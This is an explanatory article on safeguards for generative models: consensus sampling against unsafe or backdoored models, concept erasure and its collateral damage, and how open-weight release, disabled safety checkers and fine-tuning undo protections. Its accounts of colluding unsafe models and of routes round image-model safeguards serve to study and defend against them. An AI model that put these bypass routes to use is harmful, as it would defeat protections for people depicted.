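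In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) ran consensus sampling on language models as a baseline for their own method. In one test, they trained two models to end every answer with a joke and to begin it with a prefix, "Eagle:" for one model and "Topaz:" for the other. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, even with 64 attempts at each. Nearly every answer began with a prefix that the other model would hardly ever write, so the algorithm rejected the useful content along with the jokes and prefixes.

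Another test combined four models, one trained on bad medical advice and three on good advice. With $s = 1$ and 20 rounds, consensus sampling answered only 2 of 80 medical questions. With $s = 3$, the true number of safe models, it answered 78, and one of the answers was bad. The abstention rate therefore depends heavily on how many models the operator trusts. The three safe models also overlapped unusually heavily, because Narang and colleagues had trained them on the same data and changed only the random seed.

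Their own method checks agreement at every token instead of once for the whole answer. One version keeps a change to a token's probability only when all the fine-tuned models moved it in the same direction from the base model. This version answered every question and gave bad advice in 3 or 4 of 80 cases, even when three of the four models were trained on bad advice. However, it rescales the probabilities at every token, so the fixed factor $R$ no longer holds for the whole answer.

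### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes an algorithm that never abstains, Reliable Consensus Sampling. It runs the same rounds but keeps a record of the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it takes the $s$ rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance, adds up the $k - s$ largest model probabilities for each, and returns the output with the highest total. The risk bound gains a second term:

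$$q(U) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i \in S^*} p_i(U) + (1-Z)^R\, \rho(U)$$

where $\rho(U)$ is the chance that this last phase picks something harmful. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because $(1-Z)^R$ shrinks exponentially as $R$ grows. But it is small only if $R$ is much larger than $1/Z$, and with low overlap that could require thousands of rounds or more. In other words, the term is negligible only when ordinary consensus sampling would hardly ever have abstained.

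In the garden example, the record after ten failed rounds almost certainly contains the harmful picture, because model 3 produces it every time. Beaches and forests rank below it because their acceptance probability is zero. The final choice is the output with the largest single probability, and model 3 gives the harmful picture a probability of 100%. The last phase therefore returns the harmful picture at least 94% of the time. Overall, about a third of requests end with it, which is no better than the plain mixture.

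The experiments in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* simulated the unsafe models by altering the probabilities of safe ones. The reported "safe rate" is the share of requests that ended with a response from a safe model, which counts every abstention as a failure. Subtracting the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100% gives the share answered by unsafe models:

| Setting | Algorithm | Safe model's response | Unsafe model's response | Abstained |
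|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| | Reliable version | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The reliable version gave far more usable answers, but in every setting it also returned more responses from unsafe models. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with no answer. The figures also show only which model each response came from, not whether the response was harmful.

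In a further addition, when someone finds that a response was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that response the highest probability and stops using it for similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe. But this requires a judge who can recognise harm, a requirement that consensus sampling was designed to avoid.

### What a diffusion model would need

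A diffusion model does not directly give the probability of a finished image, so consensus sampling would have to compare whole denoising paths, as Vyas and colleagues did with CP-k. This works if the sampler adds random noise at each step, because each step then follows a known Gaussian distribution. The risk bound would still hold, with $U$ as the set of paths that end in a harmful image. It would also cover guided sampling, because the step probabilities are those of the actual sampler, even if its outputs do not follow the distribution the guidance formula was meant to produce.

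The difficulty is overlap, which is never higher for paths than for finished images. Suppose two models start from the same distribution of noise, and at every step their expected next states are a fixed distance apart, measured in units of the noise $\sigma_t$ added in that step. If $D^2$ is the sum of the squared distances, the overlap of their paths is

$$\Delta = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{2}\right)$$

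where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. These are the results for 50 steps, with the abstention rate for $s = 2$ and $R = 10$ when a third model shares nothing with the safe pair:

| Distance at each step | Overlap | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 99.8% |

A distance of 0.1 is a very strict requirement. If the difference is spread evenly over the 16,384 numbers in the latent for a 512-pixel image, the two models must agree to within 0.1% of $\sigma_t$ on each number. With a deterministic sampler, the paths of two models that disagree do not overlap at all.

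Vyas and colleagues made their models more alike by training them with the same sequence of random noise. The log-ratios then fell into two clearly separate groups, one of which contained all the copied pictures. But their threshold was still 500 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for $R = 10$.

SuperDiff's density estimate might provide the probability of the image itself, but it would have to be extremely accurate. The log-probability of even a tiny CIFAR-10 photograph is around 7,680 bits, so a 1% error that the models did not share would change the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of $2^{77}$.

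The models' outputs must also be in the same units. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine language models with different vocabularies by working with bytes instead of tokens. They found that combinations that favor consensus, such as products, produced better text than averages did. Image models with different encoders have no common unit, like bytes, for their latents. Text diffusion models raise another problem. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) notes that token-by-token methods need every model to be working on the same position, but models that generate text out of order may fill different positions first.

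Compute would also be a concern. With three models and 50 steps, a single round takes 150 network calls: 50 to make the image and 100 to compute the path's probability under the other two models. Ten rounds could take 1,500 calls, plus the extra calls for guidance.

### Similar models share weaknesses

Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase the overlap between models' outputs. One is to run a single language model under different system instructions, each meant to prevent a different kind of harm. Another is to have a small, trusted model write the output while larger ones supply short hints or check the result. Short, constrained answers also help, because yes-or-no answers from two models overlap far more than essays do.

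A diffusion version of the first idea, which nobody seems to have tried, could run one network under several sampling-time safeguards. Concept Removal Guidance leaves an image unchanged when its presence score stays below the threshold, so sampling under two such safeguards would follow the same path for many harmless images and diverge when one of them detected something.

The more alike the models are, the more likely they are to fail together. Three identical models overlap perfectly, so consensus sampling accepts the first output every time and adds no protection. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a secret trigger appears, than against adversarial prompts. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $k - s$ models, whereas a single adversarial prompt often works on many models.

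Narang and colleagues measured the effect of a shared fault using a version of their token-level method that accepts a token if three of the four models support it. When one model had been trained on bad medical advice, 1 of 80 answers was bad. This rose to 13 with two such models and 36 with three. They add that one supplier posing as several could create this kind of agreement.

Image models often learn from similar web data, so their faults may well coincide.

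## The concept entanglement study: what suppression does to related content

Removing one concept from a model's output often damages related ones. For example, a model that can no longer draw horses may draw donkeys badly. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that some of this damage is unavoidable whatever the method, because related concepts share part of the model's internal representation. They call this overlap "entanglement".

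### Measuring the overlap

As a diffusion model processes a prompt, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, its activation. Wang and colleagues record it halfway through sampling, at a layer where the text influences the image. A concept's region $R_c$ contains the activations of all prompts whose images show the concept, plus a small margin around each. The entanglement coefficient of a target $u$ is the share of its region that other concepts also occupy:

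$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\left(R_u \cap \bigcup_{c \ne u} R_c\right)}{\text{vol}(R_u)}$$

Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so the study estimates $\kappa$ from 50 prompts per concept, which are the same for every concept except for its name. The estimate is the share of the target's activations that lie within a set distance of any activation of a neighbouring concept. That distance is the median distance between two of the target's own activations. For each target, the study starts with ten candidate neighbours and keeps those whose average activations are most similar to the target's.

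The estimates for the five main targets are 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

### Thirteen methods compared

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four kinds of prompt. Direct prompts name the target concept, while indirect prompts only suggest it, as "a jockey at the racetrack" suggests a horse. The other two kinds name a neighbouring concept or an unrelated one, such as a cactus. A CLIP classifier gave each image one of 65 labels.

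The table shows ten of the methods. The last two columns give the classifier's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on the original model's images.

| Method | How it works | Target removed, direct prompts | Target appears, indirect prompts | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |
| UCE | Edits weights by formula | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
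| RECE | Edits weights by formula | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 80.7% | 20.9% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning | 93.7% | 12.8% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning against attacks | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| STEREO | Fine-tuning against attacks | 98.5% | 3.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |
| SEOT | Sampling time | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| SAeUron | Sampling time | 78.4% | 27.6% | 59.0% | 89.2% |
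| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | Sampling time | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
| SAFREE | Sampling time | 91.4% | 8.4% | 64.7% | 85.7% |

(The paper's summary gives STEREO 99.8% on direct prompts, but its figures for the five targets average 98.5%. SAeUron's figures leave out castle.)

On average, no method removed more than 90% of the target while preserving more than 80% of the neighbours. Sampling-time methods as a group did no better or worse than the others. Safe Latent Diffusion blocked indirect prompts better than any other method. SEOT, which alters the prompt's embedding, preserved most neighbours but let many indirect prompts through.

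The best fine-tuning methods did less damage to related concepts than Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE did at similar removal rates on direct prompts. CPE, which trains small add-ons to protect other concepts, had a removal rate of 99.6% and preserved 71.9% of neighbours, while Safe Latent Diffusion preserved 58.8%. TRUST, which fine-tunes only selected neurons, had a removal rate of 94.2% and preserved 76.4% of neighbours, while SAFREE preserved 64.7%. These figures are averages over only five targets, and results for a single method varied widely from target to target.

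### Horses and donkeys

The horse and donkey prompts differ by one word, as in "a horse in a field" and "a donkey in a field". Of the horse activations, 41% have a donkey activation close by and 78% have a mare activation close by. Counting all seven neighbours (pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra and mule) raises the share to 81%.

In the paper's sample pictures, ESD removes the horse when the prompt names it and leaves the donkey intact, but a horse returns when the prompt mentions a jockey. STEREO stops the horse from returning but spoils the donkey. The figures for horse as the target show the same pattern, with the neighbour column averaging over all seven neighbours:

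| Method | Horses removed, direct prompts | Horses appear, indirect prompts | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEOT | 81.5% | 38.5% | 97.1% | 99% |
| ESD | 80.0% | 33.5% | 81.1% | 97% |
| AdvUnlearn | 97.5% | 23.0% | 71.4% | 100% |
| STEREO | 100% | 7.5% | 14.7% | 27% |

Mares, stallions and foals are horses, so a model that cannot draw horses should fail on them too. The problem is worse for dog, whose five neighbours (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are all dogs. STEREO preserved only 1.8% of these, which is the most striking figure in the study but also roughly what complete removal of dogs should produce. SAFREE's list of terms to avoid even included sub-breeds, whose loss then counted against it. The classifier has the opposite fault on direct prompts. If the prompt asks for a dog and the model draws a beagle, the label "beagle"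 counts as a successful removal.

Cat is a fairer test, because four of its five neighbours (lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah) are different animals. AdvUnlearn removed every cat, even on indirect prompts, and preserved 72% of the neighbours. STEREO preserved 28%. Suppression therefore does damage distinct concepts, but the averages probably overstate how much.

### What the theorem establishes

The theorem concerns erasure that works on every prompt, so that none produces the target with probability above $\varepsilon$. It assumes that this probability changes by at most $L$ for each unit that the activation moves. A prompt that always produced a horse must then move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Since other concepts occupy a share $\kappa$ of the horse region, the argument goes, their activations must move too, by an average of at least

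$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

With the study's estimate of $L = 0.174$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, horse prompts must move 5.5 units and other prompts an average of 4.4. If $\kappa$ is above zero, perfect erasure and perfect preservation cannot both happen.

The proof has two gaps. First, $\kappa$ is a share of the horse region, whereas the average is over prompts for all other concepts. Horse has seven neighbours among the 64 other concepts in the study's vocabulary, so even if every prompt for those seven fell in the overlap, they would make up 11% of the prompts, not 81%. The appendix assumes a link between the two quantities and says that it holds when prompts sample each region evenly, but that condition is not enough.

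The second gap affects donkeys directly. A donkey prompt that never produces a horse does not need to move. Under the theorem's smoothness assumption, its activation can be near a horse prompt's but not identical to it, because the two prompts would then produce horses equally often. The proof extends the minimum movement to nearby activations "by continuity", but continuity alone does not guarantee any fixed amount of movement. That leaves only the claim that erasing horses must change the prompts that used to produce horses, which is nearly true by definition. The study measured damage to donkeys but did not prove that it must occur.

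The measurements suggest that suppressing a more entangled target preserves less of its neighbouring concepts. STEREO's preservation of neighbours falls steadily from 32% for castle to 1.8% for dog. Across five other targets, average preservation over four methods falls only slightly, from 65.0% for snake ($\kappa = 0.37$) to 58.8% for car ($\kappa = 0.83$).

Wang and colleagues also found that under STEREO the neighbours' activations moved almost exactly in proportion to $\kappa$, as the formula predicts. But they measured movement and overlap at different layers. At the layer where they measured movement, castle has a slightly higher overlap than cat (0.39 against 0.36), although cat's neighbours moved three times as far. The proportionality therefore depends on combining measurements from two layers. The ranking of targets is more stable than the values, so the coefficient may still be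 useful as a rough warning before a developer removes a concept.

Results on other models are mixed. On Stable Diffusion XL, ESD removed 99% of cats and preserved 91% of their neighbours, despite an estimated overlap of 0.65. On FLUX, it preserved only 36 to 41% of neighbours for dog, cat and castle, but over 95% of unrelated concepts. The study could not measure entanglement on FLUX because its estimate was near 1 even for airplane and teapot.

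### Could a better safeguard avoid the damage?

Much of it, probably. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, start from AdaVD, a sampling-time method that edits the value vectors through which each word of the prompt affects the image. AdaVD subtracts the part of each vector that points in the target's direction $t$. But the direction for Snoopy also contains whatever all cartoon characters share. Their method, CARE, records vectors for a few concepts to keep, stacks them as the rows of a matrix $B$, and subtracts along a different direction:

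$$d = \left(\frac{1}{M} B^\top B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

Here $M$ is the number of concepts to keep and $\gamma$ is now a setting that controls the trade-off. The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the kept concepts use heavily.

Suppose concepts have two coordinates, the first for "cartoon" and the second for "Snoopy", so that Snoopy is at $t = (1, 1)$. The only concept to keep is Mickey Mouse, at $(1, 0)$, and $\gamma = 0.5$. Subtracting along $t$ moves Mickey to $(0.5, -0.5)$, which loses half of the cartoon part. CARE's direction is $(0.67, 2)$, and subtracting along it moves Mickey only to $(0.9, -0.3)$. The same subtraction moves Snoopy to $(0.6, -0.2)$, which is still a cartoon but no longer Snoopy.

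In the experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a lower CLIP score on Snoopy prompts means stronger removal, and a lower FID means less change to the other images:

| Method | CLIP score, Snoopy | FID, Mickey | FID, SpongeBob | FID, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | – | – | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 27.8 | 48.1 | 55.4 | 42.0 |
| Negative prompt | 23.7 | 59.6 | 78.7 | 67.5 |
| AdaVD | 20.3 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
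| CARE | 19.4 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 2.0 |

Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts therefore did far more damage than necessary. However, the main experiments measured removal only on prompts that name the target, so they do not show whether CARE would keep a horse out of an image when the prompt mentions a racetrack but not a horse.

CARE also has a trade-off, because protecting concepts close to the erased one can weaken the removal. When Upman and colleagues removed the actor Bruce Lee and chose closely related people as the concepts to keep, his CLIP score rose from 17.2 to 22.9, meaning weaker removal. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off with methods that change the weights. Protecting tigers and panthers while erasing cats improved the tigers and panthers, but cats began to reappear.

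Nobody seems to have published a reply to Wang and colleagues, but earlier work supports their measurements. Amara and colleagues tested five weight-changing methods, and four lowered recognition of visually similar objects from 85% to about 65%. The fifth, UCE, barely lowered it but left the erased object recognisable in 42% of images. Amara and colleagues treat "kitten" as a synonym to remove along with "cat", whereas Wang and colleagues count it as a neighbour to preserve.

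Overlap may not be the only cause of damage. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the model's images of two concepts it already drew poorly, an oboe and a bell cote (a small bell shelter on a roof), got worse whichever concept was erased.

Wang and colleagues targeted only everyday objects, so their study provides no direct evidence about harmful content. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) studied nudity removal in *Erasure or Erosion?* and found that methods that strongly removed nudity often made Stable Diffusion 1.4 worse at counting, placing objects and matching colours to the right objects.

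### Why FID and CLIP score can miss it

Averaging scores over everyday captions dilutes any damage to images near the forbidden concept. Suppose 1% of the captions come near it, and a safeguard ruins all of those images, cutting their CLIP score from 31 to 20. The overall average falls by only 0.11, less than many differences between safeguards that researchers treat as negligible.

FID may not change if a model asked for a donkey produces a good photograph of a cow. AdvUnlearn would pass a test on unrelated prompts because it preserves 99.4% of them, even though it loses more than a quarter of neighbouring concepts.

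*ASCG* (Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from nudity removal. Its method uses a classifier to find where nudity is forming and steers mainly that part of the image. On COCO captions, ASCG and RECE changed images about equally, with FIDs of 10.0 and 10.3. On the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts, however, 46% of RECE's images no longer showed the requested kind of scene, compared with 8% of ASCG's.

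Counting refusals does not reveal the damage either. In *SafeGuider* (2025), Safe Latent Diffusion has a "generation success rate" of 100% on harmless prompts because its sampler always returns some picture.

### Statues, medical drawings and swimwear

For a nudity safeguard, the related content that matters is legitimate images of bodies. The moderate content policy in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) allows classical nudes, anatomical charts, breastfeeding and families in swimwear, but automatic detectors often reject such images. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three detectors on artworks and found more false alarms on contemporary art that social media platforms had censored than on nudes from the WikiArt collection. The detector with the fewest false alarms was more permissive about nudity in general and no better at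 recognising art.

The largest test of false positives covers refusals by complete image services. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pairs harmless prompts that sound risky with harmful versions. On sexual subjects, Google's Imagen 3 refused 68% of the harmless prompts and 100% of the harmful ones. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 62% and 99.5%, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with an output filter, refused 7.5% and 16.5%. Across models and categories, systems that were safer on harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

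Cheng and colleagues did not test sampling-time guidance, and no one else seems to have run a comparable test. False positives from guidance would be harder to notice. When a filter rejects an anatomical drawing, the refusal is obvious, but a guided sampler might return the drawing with the figure clothed or the anatomy wrong.

Some safety tests reward suppressing related content. One attack prompt shown in *Decoupled Safety Control* asks for an "Artemisia Gentileschi painting of female body", and a safeguard that covers the figure gets a better score. Covering it is correct if the policy bans all nudity, just as removing dogs should remove labradors, but it is a false positive if the policy exempts art. The single word "nudity" in a list of things to avoid cannot express that exemption.

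## Stable Diffusion's open release: safeguards when users hold the weights

Stability AI publicly released the image model Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022, with both its weights and the code to run them. Just over a thousand researchers had earlier access. While only they had access, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model lacked the filters OpenAI used to stop its generator, DALL-E 2, from drawing public figures. Most recent consumer hardware could run Stable Diffusion, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022).

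Stable Diffusion's developers took none of three precautions that other developers had taken in response to concerns about web-scraped training data. Schramowski and colleagues list these as keeping the model private, offering it only through a controlled service, and rigorously filtering the data before publishing.

The remaining safeguards were an output checker and a licence. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a safety classifier that is on by default but has parameters users can easily change. The model card, reproduced in DeepInfra's *stable diffusion v1 4*, says the model is intended for use with this checker, which compares each output with a fixed set of concepts. The checker flagged so many harmless images that Schramowski and colleagues left it out of their tests. Such false alarms also give ordinary users a reason to switch it off.

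The licence, Creative ML OpenRAIL-M, permits commercial use and makes users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Anyone who shares the model must include the licence, and anyone who builds a service on it must make the licence available to the service's users.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) came later as an optional pipeline in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running diffusion models. Users had to select SLD, unlike the checker, which ran by default but could be turned off.

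### Who a sampling-time safeguard binds

A safeguard in the sampler affects only people who run that sampler. It isn't stored in the weights, so anyone who leaves it out gets the unmodified base model. This is true of a simple negative prompt, a blend of aligned and base models, and the most elaborate method in the earlier sections.

An attack success rate therefore describes a model and a sampler together. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, Concept Removal Guidance lowered the rate for Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 94.9% to 16.4%. If one in ten of those requests went to a copy without the safeguard, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 16.4% + 0.1 × 94.9%, or about 24%. Even a perfect safeguard would leave it at 9.5%. The real share of unprotected requests could be much higher, because the people who most want harmful images have the most reason to use an unprotected copy. They also would not need adversarial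 prompts to get harmful images from it.

In a hosted service, the operator runs the sampler, so a user can try to get past the safeguard but cannot remove it. When a new kind of attack appears, the operator can also replace the safeguard for all later requests. But only the owner of a downloaded copy can update it. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues suggest that an independent classifier could regulate what a deployed model generates, though this would require an operator willing to run it.

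Hosting a model helps enforce a safeguard only if the host wants it. Stability AI (2023) told a US House subcommittee that open releases let developers adapt a model freely, and users can then reach it through a hosted application. The host may be unconnected to the original developer. One such host, lexica.art, apparently ran Stable Diffusion without its safety checker. Schramowski and colleagues point out that sites like this bring the model to people unaware of its problems.

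Sampler safeguards are still useful on a home computer for people who don't want unsafe images. Someone who types a country's name followed by "body" may be looking for a diagram, and SLD makes a nude result much less likely. It does not matter to this user that the safeguard can be removed. That may even be an advantage, because an artist can choose a weaker setting than a parent would.

### Training negative guidance into the weights

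Gandikota and colleagues wanted a safeguard that would stay with the file. In Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, the alternative is retraining on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Their own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), trains an existing model to make the prediction that negative guidance would have produced. It uses a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher:

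1. The copy being edited partly denoises an image of the unwanted concept $c$.
2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in that state twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with an empty prompt.
3. The training code combines the two estimates into a target.
4. It adjusts the edited copy so that its own estimate for $c$ moves towards the target.

With $\epsilon^*$ for the frozen copy and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure, the target is

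$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*(x_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon^*(x_t, c) - \epsilon^*(x_t, \varnothing)]$$

and training minimises the squared distance to it, a loss that *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the edited copy's estimate. The method needs no example images, only the concept's name, and takes 1,000 training updates.

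The pixel from the earlier examples has a noisy value of 0.2 and noise estimates of 0.5 for the empty prompt and 0.4 for the unwanted text. At $\eta = 1$, the training target for the unwanted text is 0.5 − (0.4 − 0.5) = 0.6. If training succeeds, the clean value implied by that text moves from −0.05 to −0.2, past the empty prompt's −0.125. Ordinary guidance then amplifies the reversal. At a guidance weight of 4, the combined estimate for the concept was 0.5 + 4 × (0.4 − 0.5) = 0.1 before training and is 0.5 + 4 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.9 afterward, provided that training has not changed the empty-prompt estimate. The user's own sampler therefore steers away from the concept without an extra network call.

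The drawback is that $\eta$ is fixed during training, so the artist and the parent get the same model. ESD also trains the model toward the same quotient of probabilities as Composable Diffusion's NOT, which may not define a proper distribution.

Which layers are trained determines how widely the erasure applies. The prompt enters the image network through the cross-attention layers. Training only these removes an artist's style when the prompt names the artist and leaves other styles mostly intact. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues trained the other layers, because a model can produce nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

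On the 4,703 I2P prompts, NudeNet found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from version 2.0 and 134 from ESD. A short fine-tuning run thus removed far more nudity than the expensive retraining had. ESD also had a slightly better FID than the original model, 13.68 against 14.50, perhaps because the COCO photographs used as the reference contain no nudity. Stronger erasure did more harm to pictures of ordinary objects:

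| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy in recognising ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

ESD also worked on artistic style. Thirteen people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image was by a particular artist. Imitations made without any safeguard averaged 3.21, and the average fell to 2.22 with a negative prompt, 2.00 with SLD and 1.12 with ESD. Whole objects were harder to erase. After ESD was used to erase "church", a classifier still recognised a church in 54% of images, down from 74%, and some images had lost little more than the cross.

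Later work also uses a sampler safeguard as a teacher. Pan and colleagues use the SafeCFG add-on to estimate how harmful each caption is, and the estimate determines how strongly training changes the model's response to that caption. Erasure has also become fast. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents S-GRACE, which edits the text encoder and takes four minutes per concept.

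Erasure offers less protection than Gandikota and colleagues concluded. They considered the erased weights safe to distribute and thought that even a user with access to them could not circumvent the erasure. But in tests by Kim and colleagues, most of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still produced nudity with ESD, and anyone who holds the weights can train them further. Publishing an erased model also doesn't affect copies of the original already downloaded, so the developer has to erase the concept before the first release.

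### How long erasure lasts

People often fine-tune a downloaded model to draw their own pet or to work in a particular style. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) found that this can bring back suppressed content even when every training image is harmless. The same can happen in hosted services that let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights, so controlling the sampler does not fully protect an operator who relies on erasure. The paper's remedy keeps the safety training in a small add-on, which the developer detaches before fine-tuning and reattaches afterwards. This suits a hosted service, but with a downloaded model the add-on helps only if the user reattaches it.

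Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, measured the effect by fine-tuning erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four photographs of a dog. They used three common fine-tuning methods, with 200 steps each. The table shows how often ordinary prompts, with no adversarial wording, then produced nudity:

| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
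|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

Before fine-tuning, Co-Erasing and SHACE scored almost the same on this test. They were also close on one set of adversarial prompts, at 12% and 14%, but after DreamBooth, Co-Erasing's rate rose to 77% and SHACE's to 26%. Only ResAlign and SHACE, which is Li and colleagues' own method, were designed to survive fine-tuning. The test counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity, which inflates the levels in the table, so the changes are more informative. Fine-tuning did not always raise the rate, and ESD's fell to 34%.

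SHACE builds on the idea that fine-tuning leaves some parts of a network almost unchanged. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on unrelated subjects and looked for attention heads (small units that work in parallel within a layer) whose output stayed stable. In erased models, these heads tended to return towards their original behaviour after fine-tuning. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads untouched and applies the erasure elsewhere.

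The experiments show more clearly that protecting some heads helps than that the most stable heads are the best ones to protect. When Li and colleagues erased guns without protecting any heads, the rate on ordinary prompts rose from 0% to 34% after DreamBooth. Protecting the 30 most stable heads limited it to 6%, but protecting 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones limited it to 4%. Protecting the most stable heads worked better on adversarial prompts, where the final rate was 16%, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable. Most of that gap existed before fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence about how well the erasure lasts.

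*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark that covers eleven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a few of them on newer models. It fine-tunes each erased model on harmless data, including medical images and captions in other languages. Fine-tuning on everyday photographs improved FID for all eleven methods and lowered no CLIP score, so a developer who checked only image quality would have considered it a success.

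How much safety the models lost is less clear. Alam and colleagues measure robustness as

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase in harmful output. Their safety formula puts harmful output on a scale from 0 to 100, so $\Delta$ should be in percentage points, and no change gives a score of 0.5. ESD's 0.684 after training on everyday photographs would then mean that it became slightly safer. The lowest score in the main tests, 0.011 for AdvUnlearn on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, would mean a rise of only 4.5 points. Neither fits the widespread breakdown that Alam and colleagues describe, so either the formula differs from the one they used or the losses were small.

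The two papers' results also differ on which erasure methods hold up best under fine-tuning. UCE is among the most robust in SPQR, with a score of 0.942 on everyday photographs, but its nudity rate roughly doubled in Li and colleagues' tests. ESD held up better under LoRA than under full fine-tuning in SPQR, but LoRA gave ESD its worst result in Li and colleagues' tests. In both papers, erasure can weaken unintentionally. Developers cannot yet predict from published scores how a method will fare with a particular user's training data.

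Deliberate retraining is harder to defend against. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no existing weight-editing method, including SHACE, offers a general guarantee when someone trains the model on the erased concept. Erasure is harder to undo than a sampler safeguard, which users can remove by leaving out code, but it can still be undone.

### How developers release open models now

Leading developers now build more of the protection into the model weights before releasing them. For FLUX.2 dev, Black Forest Labs combined data filtering with targeted post-training. It also supplies input and output filters with the code, and the licence requires users to run filters or review the images by hand. Stable Diffusion's 2022 release also had a safety checker and a licence, but its developers did much less to make the model itself safe.

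A licence duty gives the developer grounds to act against a business that runs the model without filters, but it does not physically stop anyone from doing so. It is a real constraint on a public website and a weak one on an anonymous user at home. Stability AI says in *Stable Safety* that it still publishes its models' code and parameters, and that the licence for its most capable models prohibits unlawful or exploitative use. It argues that openness lets researchers and authorities examine how a model operates. The research on safeguards supports this, since most of the experiments needed access to Stable Diffusion's weights or sampler. Some developers do not restrict what users may generate. Alibaba, for example, releases Qwen-Image under Apache 2.0, a general software licence with no such rules.

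The law mostly regulates what people and platforms do with generated images. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. These rules apply whether the image came from a service with safeguards or a model on a home computer, but only once someone publishes the image or threatens to.

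The European Union's AI Act requires providers of image-generating systems to mark the output as artificially generated in a machine-readable form. The Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from this one. It treats a model as a component of a system, so the duty falls most clearly on whoever builds the application or service around the weights. If that application adds the mark in its sampling or output code, anyone who runs the same weights with different code gets images without it.
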